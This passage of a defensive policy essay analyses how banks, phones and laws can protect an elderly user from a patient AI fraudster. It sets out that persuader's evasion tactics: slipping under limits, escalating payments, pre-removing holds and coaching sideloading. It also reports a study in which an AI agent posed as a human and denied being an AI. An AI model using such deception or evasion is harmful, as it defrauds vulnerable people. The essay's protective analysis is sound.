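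The power to stop payments can still be misused. Nina may expect to inherit the savings and could refuse to let her mother spend them on a cruise. Ruth needs some way to appeal, perhaps to someone at the bank who can meet her in person. Alan would coach her for that meeting too, though.

Ruth also gives up some privacy. She may not want Nina to know what she earns, gives away or owes. The bank can limit this by telling Nina only about payments above an agreed amount. FINRA proposed that brokers must tell trusted contacts about suspected fraud against customers of any age. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, objected to compulsory notice where a firm had found no sign that the customer was vulnerable. It wanted firms to notify trusted contacts only where that might help. This would protect privacy, but it would leave the firm to judge whether a calm, articulate customer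 like Ruth needed Nina's help.

Fraudsters can also exploit the arrangement by ringing Nina, pretending to be her mother's bank, and asking about Ruth's finances. Nina should ring the bank back on a number she already has.

Some users have nobody to name as a contact. Single, divorced and widowed people in the survey by DeLiema and colleagues were more likely to say they had no one to discuss things with. An institution may be able to help, since Carlin and colleagues found that the state laws had a stronger effect where older people were isolated. One firm in the British review rang a victim 11 times over six weeks. A solicitor or an accountant who charges a fixed fee could also act as the contact. As a last resort, the authorities can restrict a victim's accounts, which Singapore's police sometimes do.

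### Choosing an adviser in advance

Ruth should choose her adviser while nobody is asking her for money, because by the eleventh week she might well choose "Margaret".

1. She picks someone she has known for years and met in person, who doesn't owe her money or want to borrow any. She picks a reserve in the same way.
2. She asks whether they are willing, and whether they would be comfortable telling her no.
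3. They agree on what calls for a conversation, such as any first payment above $5,000 or any request to keep a payment secret.
4. They save each other's numbers and agree to use only those.
5. She gives both names to her bank and her broker, and asks each what it will tell them and whether it will hold a payment while they talk.
6. They settle on a few questions for the adviser to ask: how Ruth met the person, who first mentioned money, and whether anyone has told her what to say.
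7. They try it once with an ordinary payment, such as a new boiler, so that a later call about a large payment doesn't feel like an accusation.

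## Keeping protections on when the user has been persuaded to remove them

In the eleventh week, Ruth could tell her bank that Nina no longer needs to approve her payments. She could also end the hold on new recipients and switch off the guardian on her phone. If the bank and the phone make these changes immediately, Alan can get past all three protections with one argument, by persuading Ruth that she doesn't need protecting. It might flatter her by saying that a retired surveyor can surely read a set of accounts without her daughter's permission.

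Precommitment prevents Ruth from immediately lifting a restriction she accepted earlier, so persuading her to lift it has no effect for a while. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. He also blocked their ears with wax, so the Sirens couldn't persuade the people who could untie him.

### Quick to tighten and slow to loosen

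Most restrictions have to be removable, so the designer's main choice is how long removal takes. British gambling firms must make it faster to add protection than to remove it. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* gives the wording in force since 30 September 2026. A customer who lowers her deposit limit gets the lower limit immediately. To raise it, she must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request, so the old limit stays if she does nothing.

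Firms must also prompt customers to set a limit when they register or make their first deposit, and present this as the default choice. Ruth's guardian could also offer her the strict settings on the day she installs it, months before she hears from Alan.

Gamstop, a British service that lets people exclude themselves from online gambling, is much stricter and never lifts an exclusion early. When the minimum period ends, the exclusion continues for another seven years unless the person phones to remove it, according to Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it*. Gamstop then waits at least 24 hours before removing it. Such strictness suits gambling because nobody urgently needs to gamble, whereas Ruth might urgently need her savings for a new roof.

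The wait for removing a protection should be at least as long as the protection itself. Suppose Ruth's bank holds a first large payment for three days, but lets her turn the hold off with one day's notice. Alan would tell her to turn it off first:

effective wait = min(wait on the payment, wait to remove the rule) = min(3 days, 1 day) = 1 day

Alan can also try to get the hold removed in advance. In the third week it could suggest that Ruth end the hold so that she can pay her builder promptly, and the hold would then be gone by the eleventh week. The bank can make this harder by restoring the hold a week after it is removed and by telling Nina whenever Ruth asks to remove it.

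Phones have similar settings. With Stolen Device Protection, an iPhone user who is away from familiar places has to pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass it again before changing critical settings. Switching off the protection takes the same hour, according to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*. The user can't avoid the wait by changing those settings on Apple's website, and the protection carries over to a new iPhone. But Apple designed it to stop thieves, so by default it doesn't apply at home, where Ruth probably reads most of Alan's messages. She would have to choose the "Always" option in advance for the delay to apply there.

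Android's Advanced Protection leaves a bigger gap. While it is on, the user can't turn off Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, or install apps from unknown sources. But the user can turn off Advanced Protection as a whole with a fingerprint or PIN, as Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* explains. Alan would only have to talk Ruth into changing one setting instead of several.

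A strict setting can also interfere with the guardian. According to the security firm Bitdefender, Advanced Protection on Android 17 denies the firm's app a permission it needs for web and chat protection, so customers have to choose between Advanced Protection and those features. A guardian that reads Ruth's messages might well need the same permission.

### Android's one-day wait

Some fraudsters want control of the victim's phone as well as money. They talk the victim into *sideloading* an app, or installing it from a website or a message instead of the phone's usual store. They then ask for accessibility access, which lets the app read the screen and act for the user, as Android Authority explains. If Ruth installed such an app, it might be able to switch off her guardian or confirm a payment without further persuasion.

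Google now requires developers to verify their identity and register their apps. To install an app from an unverified developer, users must go through a slow process that Google calls the "advanced flow". Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains which kind of scammer control each step is meant to break.

| Step | What it breaks | What a persuader can still do |
|---|---|---|
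| Turn on developer mode in the phone's settings | Bypassing the protection with one hurried tap | Send step-by-step instructions |
| Confirm that nobody is coaching you | Coaching of a user who already has doubts | Tell the user what to answer |
| Restart the phone and unlock it | A phone call or remote-access session in progress | Ring back |
| Wait 24 hours | Urgency | Stay in touch for a day |
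| Confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN | Changes by someone other than the user | Get the user to confirm |
| See a warning before each installation | Installing an unverified app without realising it | Tell the user to tap "Install anyway" |

The coaching question is the weakest step against a skilled persuader. *Take a look* (Simons, 2026) describes a screenshot in which users have to say whether someone asked them to allow sideloading. A fraudster can tell the victim beforehand that the bank's security team doesn't count. The question may still help people who are already uneasy, and it takes everyone else a few seconds.

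Restarting the phone is a better step, because it ends the call however persuasive the caller is. But the caller can ring back two minutes later, so the wait has to follow the restart. Google's Android chief, Sameer Samat, explained the reason for the wait in an interview reported in The Hacker News' *Google Adds 24-Hour Wait for Unverified App Sideloading* (2026). He said people can probably find out within a day that their relative isn't in jail or that their bank account isn't under attack.

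A one-day wait would stop many callers, but not William's fake inspectors, who kept going for three days. Alan would tell Ruth about the wait in advance and then wait it out.

Android also refuses some changes during a call with someone who isn't in the user's contacts. According to Kleidermacher, the user can't disable Play Protect, sideload an app for the first time or grant accessibility access. The block on disabling Play Protect works on Android 6 and later, while the other two need Android 16. These blocks last until the call ends, unlike the 30-second pause in financial apps. The victim has to hang up and then follow the caller's instructions from memory, which is hard for someone who is confused. This doesn't hinder Alan, because it puts its instructions in writing.

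### The rollout and the ways around it

Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports that the rollout began in August 2026. On 30 September the registration requirement took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for apps from seven participating stores. It doesn't yet apply to apps that people sideload directly, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, so a victim who follows a link in a message to a fake banking app can still install it without the one-day wait. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 and will reach every source of apps over several months, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Until then, nobody can measure how the wait affects this kind of fraud.

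Even after that, installations through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers install apps from a computer, will be exempt from both registration and the wait. Developers have good reason to want this exemption, since they may install test versions of an app many times a day. But a fraudster who can see Ruth's laptop screen could talk her through connecting her phone and using the tool, and an AI persuader can give the patient, clear instructions this takes. Google could put the exemption behind the same one-time wait, which would delay a developer by one day on each new phone.

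The fraud group could also register its app. Google says registration takes less than ten minutes. A full account requires an identity check, but criminals can recruit or pay someone to pass it. Students and hobbyists can skip the check if they share their apps with no more than 50 authorised devices. That limit would ruin a fraud that relies on infecting thousands of phones, but it matters less to a group that has spent weeks on each of a few wealthy victims, if it can also persuade them to authorise their devices.

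The wait protects each user only once. After it, the user can allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely, and the indefinite permission can carry over to a new phone, according to Android Authority's *Google just gave Android power users a huge sideloading win* (2026). Honest users have a strong reason to choose the indefinite permission, because their unregistered apps can't get normal updates if they switch it off. Google's Mishaal Rahman defends blocking updates because an installed app could later receive a malicious one. A permission for one named developer would deal with that risk more narrowly, letting a user update a favourite app without also allowing one from Alan.

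### The objection from openness

Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), an open letter from 54 organisations including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Tor Project, objects that developers who never use Google's store must now get Google's permission to reach Android users. The letter warns that Google could disable any app for any reason, and that registration would create a database of developers that governments might demand to see. It also argues that Android's existing protections are sufficient and that Google has presented no evidence otherwise.

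Google replies that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations, so most people will never face the wait. This addresses the complaint about inconvenience better than the complaint about Google's power. An app from an activist who can't safely give Google their name may have only a few hundred users, but they could be the people who need it most.

Android Authority's readers were mostly unhappy too. In its poll of more than 7,300 people, 79% said either that the rules hurt Android's openness or that Google's approach was overkill. These readers are far more likely than Ruth to sideload apps, so the poll is weak evidence of what ordinary users think, but most of the burden falls on people like them.

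The campaign's strongest point is that Google could lengthen the wait or remove the option without asking the phone's owner. According to Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, the flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without updating Android itself. This would be less of a problem if the wait were a precommitment Ruth chose for herself, for example if her phone let her pick one day, seven days or no wait when she set it up. But many people would pick no wait, and some of them would later meet a persuader.

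### When the user still insists

Sometimes the user still wants to pay after the wait ends. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that a 64-year-old woman in Singapore gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. A minister cited her case in support of a law for people who "refuse to believe that they are being scammed" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Introduction of the Protection From Scams Bill*, 2024).

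Singapore's Protection from Scams Act took effect on 1 July 2025 and lets police issue *restriction orders*, which require banks to restrict a person's accounts. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), an officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to give to one, or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, and police may issue it only as a last resort, after trying other ways to convince the person.

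An order blocks transfers out of the person's accounts, cash machine withdrawals and all borrowing, including credit card payments. By default, it is sent to all seven major retail banks so the person can't switch to an account at another one. Police can add a smaller bank if they suspect the person will pay the scammer from an account there. The person can apply to the police for access to money for daily expenses and bills.

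The first part of the test requires a judgement about content, because an officer has to decide that Alan is a scammer. But the officer doesn't have to win the argument with Ruth. Police can look up who owns the platform, ask Nina what she knows, and act on that evidence even if Ruth has an answer to all of it.

Police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk of paying the scammer, and two had ended after reaching the limit of five extensions. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and police had approved the requests.

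An order can last for at most

30 days × (1 + 5 extensions) = 180 days

Police must have issued the two full-length orders in the law's first seven weeks, because it had been in effect for only 229 days. Officers renewed each order five times, which suggests that about half a year of protection wasn't enough. The ministry didn't report what those two people did with their money afterwards. Of the three orders that had ended, only one ended because the danger had passed. This sample is too small to give a success rate, and the nine other people may yet change their minds, but it is a reason not to assume that time alone will free someone from a persuader.

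The orders also don't cover every way of moving money. Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, acknowledged that scammers might turn to cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies and e-wallets, but said the government would start with banks. An order would not cover money that Ruth had already moved to an exchange.

### The argument from autonomy

Ruth is a competent adult and the savings are hers. She could put them all into a failing restaurant, or give them to a cause that Nina can't stand, without anyone's permission. A restriction order takes that freedom away because an officer thinks she is wrong about Alan, and the officer could be mistaken. The Singaporean site MAJU called the law's powers "perhaps some of the most intrusive" of their kind. In *Tough love to help scam victims who refuse to help themselves*, Cheong (2024) accepted that the law may look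 like overreach but defended it as a last resort for people who keep emptying their accounts despite compelling evidence of fraud.

The objection is weakest against restrictions that people choose for themselves. If Ruth asked her bank in January to hold any large payment for a week, the bank is following her instructions when it does so in May. But by May she says she has changed her mind, and people often have good reasons for that. She knows more about the platform than she did in January, but she has also spent weeks talking to Alan. The bank doesn't have to decide whether her judgment was better in January or in May, because the payment goes ahead if she still wants it a week later.

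Restriction orders lack this consent. A law could let people sign up, while they are well, for stronger intervention later, perhaps with a named relative who must support any order. Such orders would be easier to defend, but many future victims would never sign up because they don't expect to be fooled.

The government defends imposing the orders on people who haven't consented partly on the grounds that the orders are temporary and made case by case, as Fintech News Singapore reports. Delaying a choice is different from forbidding it. An honest investment will usually still be available after a week, and if it isn't, Ruth can probably find another. If Alan's platform is a fraud, any money she sends may be gone for good. But a delay can amount to a ban when the opportunity has a deadline, such as the purchase of a particular house, and six months is a large part of the time some elderly people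 have left.

The financial cost of a mistaken delay is usually small. Suppose Ruth wants to move her $240,000 into an honest investment that would earn four percentage points a year more than her savings account, and police stop her for six months:

cost if the investment is honest = $240,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 = $4,800

loss prevented if it is a fraud = $240,000

If *p* is the probability of fraud, the order saves money on average when

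p × 240,000 > (1 − p) × 4,800

which is true for any *p* above about 2%. By this reckoning, the police could restrict the accounts of nearly 50 honest investors to protect one victim. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the calculation leaves out what it is like to ask a police officer for grocery money. So the high standard in Singapore's law makes sense even though a much lower one would save more money.

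A gentler order would reduce that burden by letting regular bills go through and allowing a small daily withdrawal, while still blocking large transfers. Singapore's government has decided not to prioritise this because its banks say it would require significant changes to their systems. The expense is hard to justify with only a dozen people under orders, but full restrictions make officers slower to use the power when a partial limit would be enough.

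The right of appeal is also limited. The person under the order, or anyone who shares an account with them, can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal, as it must, because otherwise Alan could have Ruth appeal and pay on the same afternoon. But the commissioner heads the force that issued the order. An independent tribunal would be a better check, provided it saw the evidence about the platform and didn't judge the appeal by how sensible Ruth sounded.

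### Who can be trusted to lift the rule

Whoever can lift a protection is worth persuading. Alan might find Ruth's bank easier to deal with than Ruth, especially if the bank has a busy support line. Suppose its staff wrongly grant one request in a hundred, and each call goes to someone who can't see the earlier refusals. An AI imitating Ruth could ring 100 times, and the probability that at least one call succeeds would be

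1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The bank can prevent most of this by recording refusals where all its staff can see them, and by calling Ruth back on her usual number. It can also remove the support staff's power to shorten a wait, so that nobody can talk them into it. The guardian's own model shouldn't be able to shorten a wait either, because Alan could fool it.

Fraudsters can also impersonate whoever has the power to restrict accounts. Victims in Singapore lost S$242.9 million to scammers posing as officials in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore scam losses fall to $913m in 2025* (2026). Now that the police can restrict someone's accounts, a caller could claim to have done so and demand a payment to lift the order. The government can reduce this risk by publicising that no genuine order requires a payment.

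Abuse by the real holder of these powers is harder to prevent. An officer could use an order against someone for reasons unrelated to fraud, and Google could use its gate against a competitor's app. Keep Android Open quotes a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which expects authorities to use any such gate to block things they don't like. In *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, opposition politician He (2026) asked for police interventions against scams to be "fair, transparent and understandable" to the public. Publishing the number of orders, their length and the results of appeals would help outsiders notice misuse, as would requiring a second body to approve any extension.

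| Who can lift the rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user, immediately | Android's Advanced Protection | One persuasive conversation is enough |
| The user, after a wait | British gambling deposit limits | The persuader can keep the user convinced, or start the wait early |
| A named person | Nina's approval of large payments | Nina may be unavailable, have her own interests, or believe Alan's story |
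| An institution | Singapore's restriction orders | It may not notice the fraud, may abuse its power, and has staff whom a persuader can deceive |

Combining two of these protections helps only if the user has to satisfy both. If Ruth could unlock her savings either by waiting a week or by getting Nina's consent, Alan would choose whichever was easier. If she had to do both, Alan would have to keep her convinced for a week and also persuade Nina.

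That would be excessive for her grocery money, which she should be able to spend at once. It is reasonable for the savings she rarely touches, as long as the emergency exceptions described earlier still apply. Ruth should also be able to end the arrangement altogether, with perhaps a month's notice and a letter to Nina. Alan could wait out the month, but Nina would be asking questions during that time.

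## Campaigns slow enough to fit within limits and delays

A month's notice does little to stop a persuader that has already spent eleven weeks on Ruth. Many of the protections described so far slow the persuader down or catch unusual actions, and a patient persuader can wait out the delays and avoid doing anything unusual. Alan can keep its messages short enough for the rate limit and its requests for money too small to trigger a hold. After a few months, it no longer counts as a recent contact. It can also tell Ruth in advance that her bank will hold a payment for three days, so that the delay seems routine.

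Slow frauds appear to be growing in Britain while rushed ones decline. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts 6,016 cases of police or bank impersonation in 2025, down from 29,406 in 2021. Romance scams nearly doubled over the same period, from 3,270 to 6,335. Romance scam victims made 9.7 payments each on average, usually starting with small ones, while victims of police or bank impersonation made about three. UK Finance thinks publicity and payment warnings probably explain the fall in impersonation. Warnings like these teach people that a real bank never asks them to move money to a "safe account", which doesn't help someone who believes they are sending £600 to a boyfriend.

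### Hook, line and sinker

The closest criminal equivalent to Alan is *romance-baiting*, in which a fraudster builds a romance or friendship over weeks and then introduces a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from these operations and five victims for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Most of the insiders were low-level workers in Southeast Asian compounds, and most of those workers had survived trafficking. INTERPOL reports that scam centres now exist worldwide and involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them forced to work there.

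The scam has three stages. In the *hook*, workers send "wrong number" texts or messages from dating profiles to large numbers of people and drop anyone who has little money or keeps raising doubts. In the *line*, they talk to the remaining targets every day for weeks or months and gradually mention their own success with investments. In the *sinker*, senior staff take over and move the victim onto the platform, often let them withdraw a small profit, and then press for larger sums.

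Most of the labour goes into conversation. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the hook and the line, while the other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and the technology. The conversations are scripted and mostly text, so a language model could take over much of the work. All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used it daily, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described an AI running the whole line stage, because trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

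That may not stay true for long. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic exposed a network of dating apps that used its Claude models to pose as most of their members. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’*. The studio behind the apps hired real people mainly for video calls. One analyst told CNA that the apps were meant to keep users paying to chat, not to take their retirement savings. But keeping up the conversation is the same kind of work in both cases.

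### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could manage the line stage. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. Both partners followed a plan for the week based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic.

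The agent took minutes to answer, split long replies into short bursts and added typos. It went offline at night and sent a friendly message if the volunteer went quiet. It kept a summary of each day's chat so it could bring up what the volunteer had told it. If anyone asked, it denied being an AI.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%. Only 22 people finished the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The volunteers also trusted the AI more, as measured by a combined score from three questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, and it was not statistically significant for how reliable the partners seemed. Most volunteers sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages.

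Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over $240,000. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, which may account for some of the gap. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, and the others had agreed to chat every day, which Alan can't demand of Ruth. Real fraudsters have months of practice that the university employees lacked. Still, the agent kept up a believable friendship for a week, which is the work most people in a scam compound do.

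The contact limits proposed earlier would barely have restricted this agent. Its instructions called for messages of 10 to 30 words, with minutes between replies, so it would rarely have reached a cap of 50 words every two minutes. Real fraudsters' conversations would also fit within a daily allowance of 150 words. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) uses a collection of 83 of them, which average about 638 messages each, or about eight a day if spread over eleven weeks. If Alan wrote half of those messages at 20 words each, it would send 80 words a day. At that rate, however, the limit of 1,000 words in total for an unconfirmed sender would stop it after about twelve days.

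Reading the messages wouldn't have helped much either. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations covering the hook and the line, and ran three companies' content filters on them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of fake tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and all of those flags were on harmless messages. The companies built these filters for general moderation, so a specialised guardian might do better, but it would have the same difficulty because the fraudster is just being friendly for most of the campaign.

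### What patience costs the attacker

The effort of holding a long conversation used to protect people like Ruth. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) is about attacks on computers, but its reasoning also applies to persuasion. Attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and making a crude attack on millions. Cheap language models could let them tailor an attack to each of a very large number of people, including those with little to steal.

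For a fraud group,

profit per target = probability of success × amount stolen − cost of the attempt

Suppose a target yields $2,000 with probability 2%, which is $40 on average, and that friction halves the probability.

| | Human labour, $20 per target | Automated, $1 per target |
|---|---|---|
| No friction | $40 − $20 = $20 | $40 − $1 = $39 |
| With friction | $20 − $20 = $0 | $20 − $1 = $19 |

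Friction eliminates the human group's profit, but the automated group still makes nearly as much per target as the human group did before friction was added. The automated group can recover most of what it lost by approaching twice as many people, for a profit of 2 × $19 = $38. To make the automated fraud unprofitable, friction would have to cut the probability of success from 2% to 0.05%, stopping 39 of every 40 frauds that would have worked.

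Ruth still benefits from the friction, which halves her risk. But friction that made human fraudsters give up may not deter automated ones. If they double the number of people they approach, just as many people will lose money as before.

The $1 is a plausible order of magnitude. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play the seller in a scam where people pay in advance for the delivery of free furniture. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each, including the model that played the buyer. One such conversation a day for eleven weeks would cost

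77 × $0.0151 ≈ $1.16

The comparison is rough because the buyers weren't people and half of the conversations that ended in payment were over by the third turn. Each reply in a long friendship costs more because the model has to process more text. The fraud group also needs accounts, phone numbers and a platform.

Defenders could try to raise the cost by wasting the fraudsters' time with decoys, which are AI agents that pose as victims. In a simulation in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), fraud stopped being profitable only when about 58% of the targets were decoys. The exact share depends on what the fraudsters earn and spend. In the example above, without friction, it would be

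1 − cost per target / $40

or 50% for human labour and 97.5% for automation. Nobody is going to outnumber real people with decoys by 39 to one.

Adding friction makes more sense near the end of a campaign. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the groups trust only their most skilled people with the final stage, and the researchers expect this to continue after the other stages are automated. A hold that starts when Ruth tries to make a large payment takes up those people's time, which costs the group more than a cent and a half.

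### Small payments over months and years

The Star's *Elon Musk ‘needed’ her to save his business* (2026) describes a 75-year-old woman in Singapore who had been in touch since 2022 with scammers posing as Elon Musk. They met her on TikTok, moved to WhatsApp, and used AI to imitate him on video calls. Her family didn't notice because the scammers contacted her in the middle of the night. They said Musk needed money to save his company, and she sent about S$600,000.

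A 75-year-old Singapore woman who thought she was speaking to Elon Musk sent S$1,000 to S$2,000 at a time so that the bank wouldn't find the transfers suspicious, according to The Star. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports transfers of S$1,000 to S$5,000 to various accounts over three to four years. At those amounts, she would have made between 120 and 600 transfers. Singapore's half-of-balance rule didn't exist yet, but it would have made little difference, since S$2,000 is only 4% of S$50,000, the smallest balance it covers. Her bank raised the alarm in April 2025, when she tried to send S$67,000.

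She didn't believe the police or her daughters. In July she became the first person to receive a restriction order. With her accounts restricted, she contacted an estate agent about selling her home, and when her husband of 50 years refused, she told him she wanted a divorce. Police extended the order the maximum five times, and it ended on 5 January 2026.

3 years / 180 days ≈ 6

4 years / 180 days ≈ 8

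The fraud had therefore lasted six to eight times as long as the six-month maximum for an order. In March 2026 she was still talking to "Musk". Her daughters now manage her money under a lasting power of attorney, which has no such limit. She was diagnosed with psychosis in late 2025, so her case is a poor guide to how long most victims would go on believing. But her small transfers would have looked just as ordinary coming from anyone else.

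A temporary order worked better for "Charlie", a man in his seventies whose case The Star also describes. He had put S$8,000 into a fake trading app, and police called and visited him for more than two weeks without convincing him that it was fake. They restricted his accounts in November 2025. In January he tried to withdraw his money from the app, couldn't, and finally believed them. An investment scammer eventually has to explain why the victim can't withdraw his profits, but "Musk" was asking for help, so he never had to pay anything back.

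A fixed threshold also failed to protect an 81-year-old woman in Alberta. Canada's money-laundering rules set a reporting threshold of C$10,000, according to Western Standard. Investment Executive's *Elderly fraud victim suing bank* reports that, starting in March 2018, fraudsters persuaded her to go to her bank 26 times in ten months for bank drafts, mostly for just under that amount. She lost C$241,730.

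She fell for several scams, including a fake lottery and people posing as tax officials, rather than one long friendship like Alan's. She sued the bank for not stepping in, and the bank replied that it had no duty to. The court decided only which questions the bank must answer before trial, not whether it was liable. But the tellers saw her in person 26 times, and someone adding up the drafts would have had good reason to ask about them by the third or fourth.

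Smaller payments can be even harder to notice. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review of 60 cases by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a victim who lost over £72,000 in a year through 403 payments averaging about £180. The bank later acknowledged that it had missed the pattern. The FCA also found that banks are less likely to flag payments to a recipient they already regard as trusted.

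### Adding up the payments

That habit undermines the suggestion made earlier, that a bank should treat a recipient as new until the customer has sent them a comparable amount. Suppose "comparable" means at least half as much. Alan could start with $50 and ask for twice as much every week:

$50 + $100 + $200 + … + $102,400 = $204,750

These twelve payments would take eleven weeks, and only the first $50 would count as a payment to a new recipient.

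A cumulative total closes this gap. Ruth's bank could add up what she has sent over the past 90 days to all recipients it hasn't verified, and hold payments once the total passes $25,000. The hold would catch Alan's ninth payment, after Ruth had lost $12,750. If the Alberta customer's drafts were equal and evenly spaced, the same limit would have caught the third one, about three weeks in, after she had lost around $18,600.

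The total has to cover all unverified recipients, because "Musk" used various accounts. It should also include cash, cards, gift cards and bank drafts. In some cases the FCA reviewed, bank investigators had left out cash withdrawals and gift cards. Other victims moved to another bank and kept paying from there, and one bank's total won't include those payments unless the banks share their totals.

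The hold would also interrupt honest customers. Someone paying a new care home $9,000 a month would trigger it with the third payment, and someone paying for a new kitchen might trigger it sooner. The bank can prevent most repeat interruptions by verifying the care home's account once and leaving it out of the total after that.

Even a cumulative limit only slows Alan down. Alan could stay just under $25,000 every 90 days and still take Ruth's $240,000 in a little over 800 days. Daily conversation for that long would cost about $12 at Squire's prices. A limit that never resets would stop Alan sooner, but it would eventually stop payments to honest gardeners and piano teachers too.

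### Letting a friendship age without trusting it with money

Limits on recent contacts have to end at some point, or Ruth could never make a new friend. If they end after six months, Alan only has to wait six months. A guardian can handle this by treating conversation and payments separately. A contact's freedom to talk to Ruth could grow with time, while payments to that contact, or to anyone the contact recommends, stay under the rules for strangers until something other than the passage of time changes that.

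That something should be an event that waiting alone can't bring about. Nina might meet the person, or Ruth might reach them through an organisation whose number she found herself. Alan could hire someone to turn up for coffee, but the fraud group would then need a person in the right town, which would cost far more than $1 per target. Such an event still shows only that somebody exists, so it shouldn't lift the limit on large payments.

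The drawback is that some genuine friendships can't pass the test. A housebound user who has known a friend online for ten years without meeting them would have to wait three days to lend them money. She might reasonably find this insulting, but it is a smaller imposition than restricting the conversation itself, which is probably what she values most.

### A regular look by someone outside

A campaign designed to avoid every trigger can run for years if nobody checks the payments until a trigger goes off. Ruth could instead arrange for Nina or an accountant to review her payments every three months, whether or not anything seems wrong. The reviewer would see who received money, when the payments began and how much they add up to. Three years of transfers to unfamiliar accounts are much easier to spot when they are listed together.

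The woman in Singapore lost an average of about S$16,700 a month, if the fraud ran for three years. Suppose each review had an even chance of exposing it. On average the first review would come half an interval after the fraud began, and it would take one more review to catch it:

quarterly: (1.5 + 3) months × S$16,700 ≈ S$75,000

monthly: (0.5 + 1) months × S$16,700 ≈ S$25,000

Both are far below S$600,000. The calculation optimistically assumes that each review gives a fresh chance. A reviewer who accepts "I'm helping a friend with his business" in March will probably accept it again in June. Changing the reviewer every year would help, and also give Alan less time to befriend them.

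Reviews take time and expose private spending, so a summary limited to recipients from the past few years is better than a full statement. The reviewer also needs a way to act. In one case the FCA examined, a victim's father told the local branch about the fraud, and the bank did nothing. The fraud went on for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Some banks were reluctant to act on such reports because relatives weren't authorised to speak for the customer. Ruth can avoid this by naming the reviewer to her bank beforehand and agreeing that a report from the reviewer will start a hold.

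Banks sometimes do this kind of review themselves. One firm checked a victim's account every week for two months after confirming the fraud. Doing that for every customer would be expensive, but sending an automatic yearly summary to a named reviewer would cost very little.

### The first large action

The S$67,000 transfer that finally alerted Standard Chartered was more than 13 times as large as any earlier payment Mothership reports the woman making. By then the relationship was about three years old. If the bank had treated the length of the relationship as a sign of safety, she might have lost that money too.

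So the first large payment should trigger a hold and an outside check, no matter how long Ruth has known the person. The same applies to other first-time transactions, such as a loan, the sale of her home or a cryptocurrency purchase. The FCA praises banks that investigated a customer's first cryptocurrency payment, which sometimes revealed that a fraudster was directing the customer. In a quarter of the FCA's cases, victims had taken out loans, borrowed from friends and family, or sold possessions to raise the money.

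Most people do these things only a few times in their lives, so even a week's delay would be little inconvenience to honest customers overall. It would be a real burden on someone buying a house at auction, who would need to arrange the check in advance. Alan could avoid the delay by never asking for anything large, but it would then have to collect the money in small sums, under the cumulative limit and where the reviewer can see them.

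### When no payment follows

All of these measures need an action to count, hold or review. If Alan wanted Ruth to stop trusting Nina, or to vote for a particular candidate, her bank and any reviewer might have nothing to see. A guardian that can hold a transfer for three days can't hold a change of opinion, which is unlikely to fade while Alan keeps writing.

The bond can do harm of its own. Linderman (2026), in *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway*, describes how Jean Booth exchanged messages for eight months with a scammer calling himself Donnie, whom she had never met or spoken to on the phone. On the day he was supposed to fly in, she sat in a restaurant checking her phone. Part of her knew he wouldn't come, but she was still in love with him. By then her life had fallen apart, partly because of Donnie, and she had moved into her father's house.

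In Singapore, the restriction order and the power of attorney protected what was left of the family's savings, but they did not change what the woman believed about "Musk" and could not undo the damage that belief had done to her marriage.

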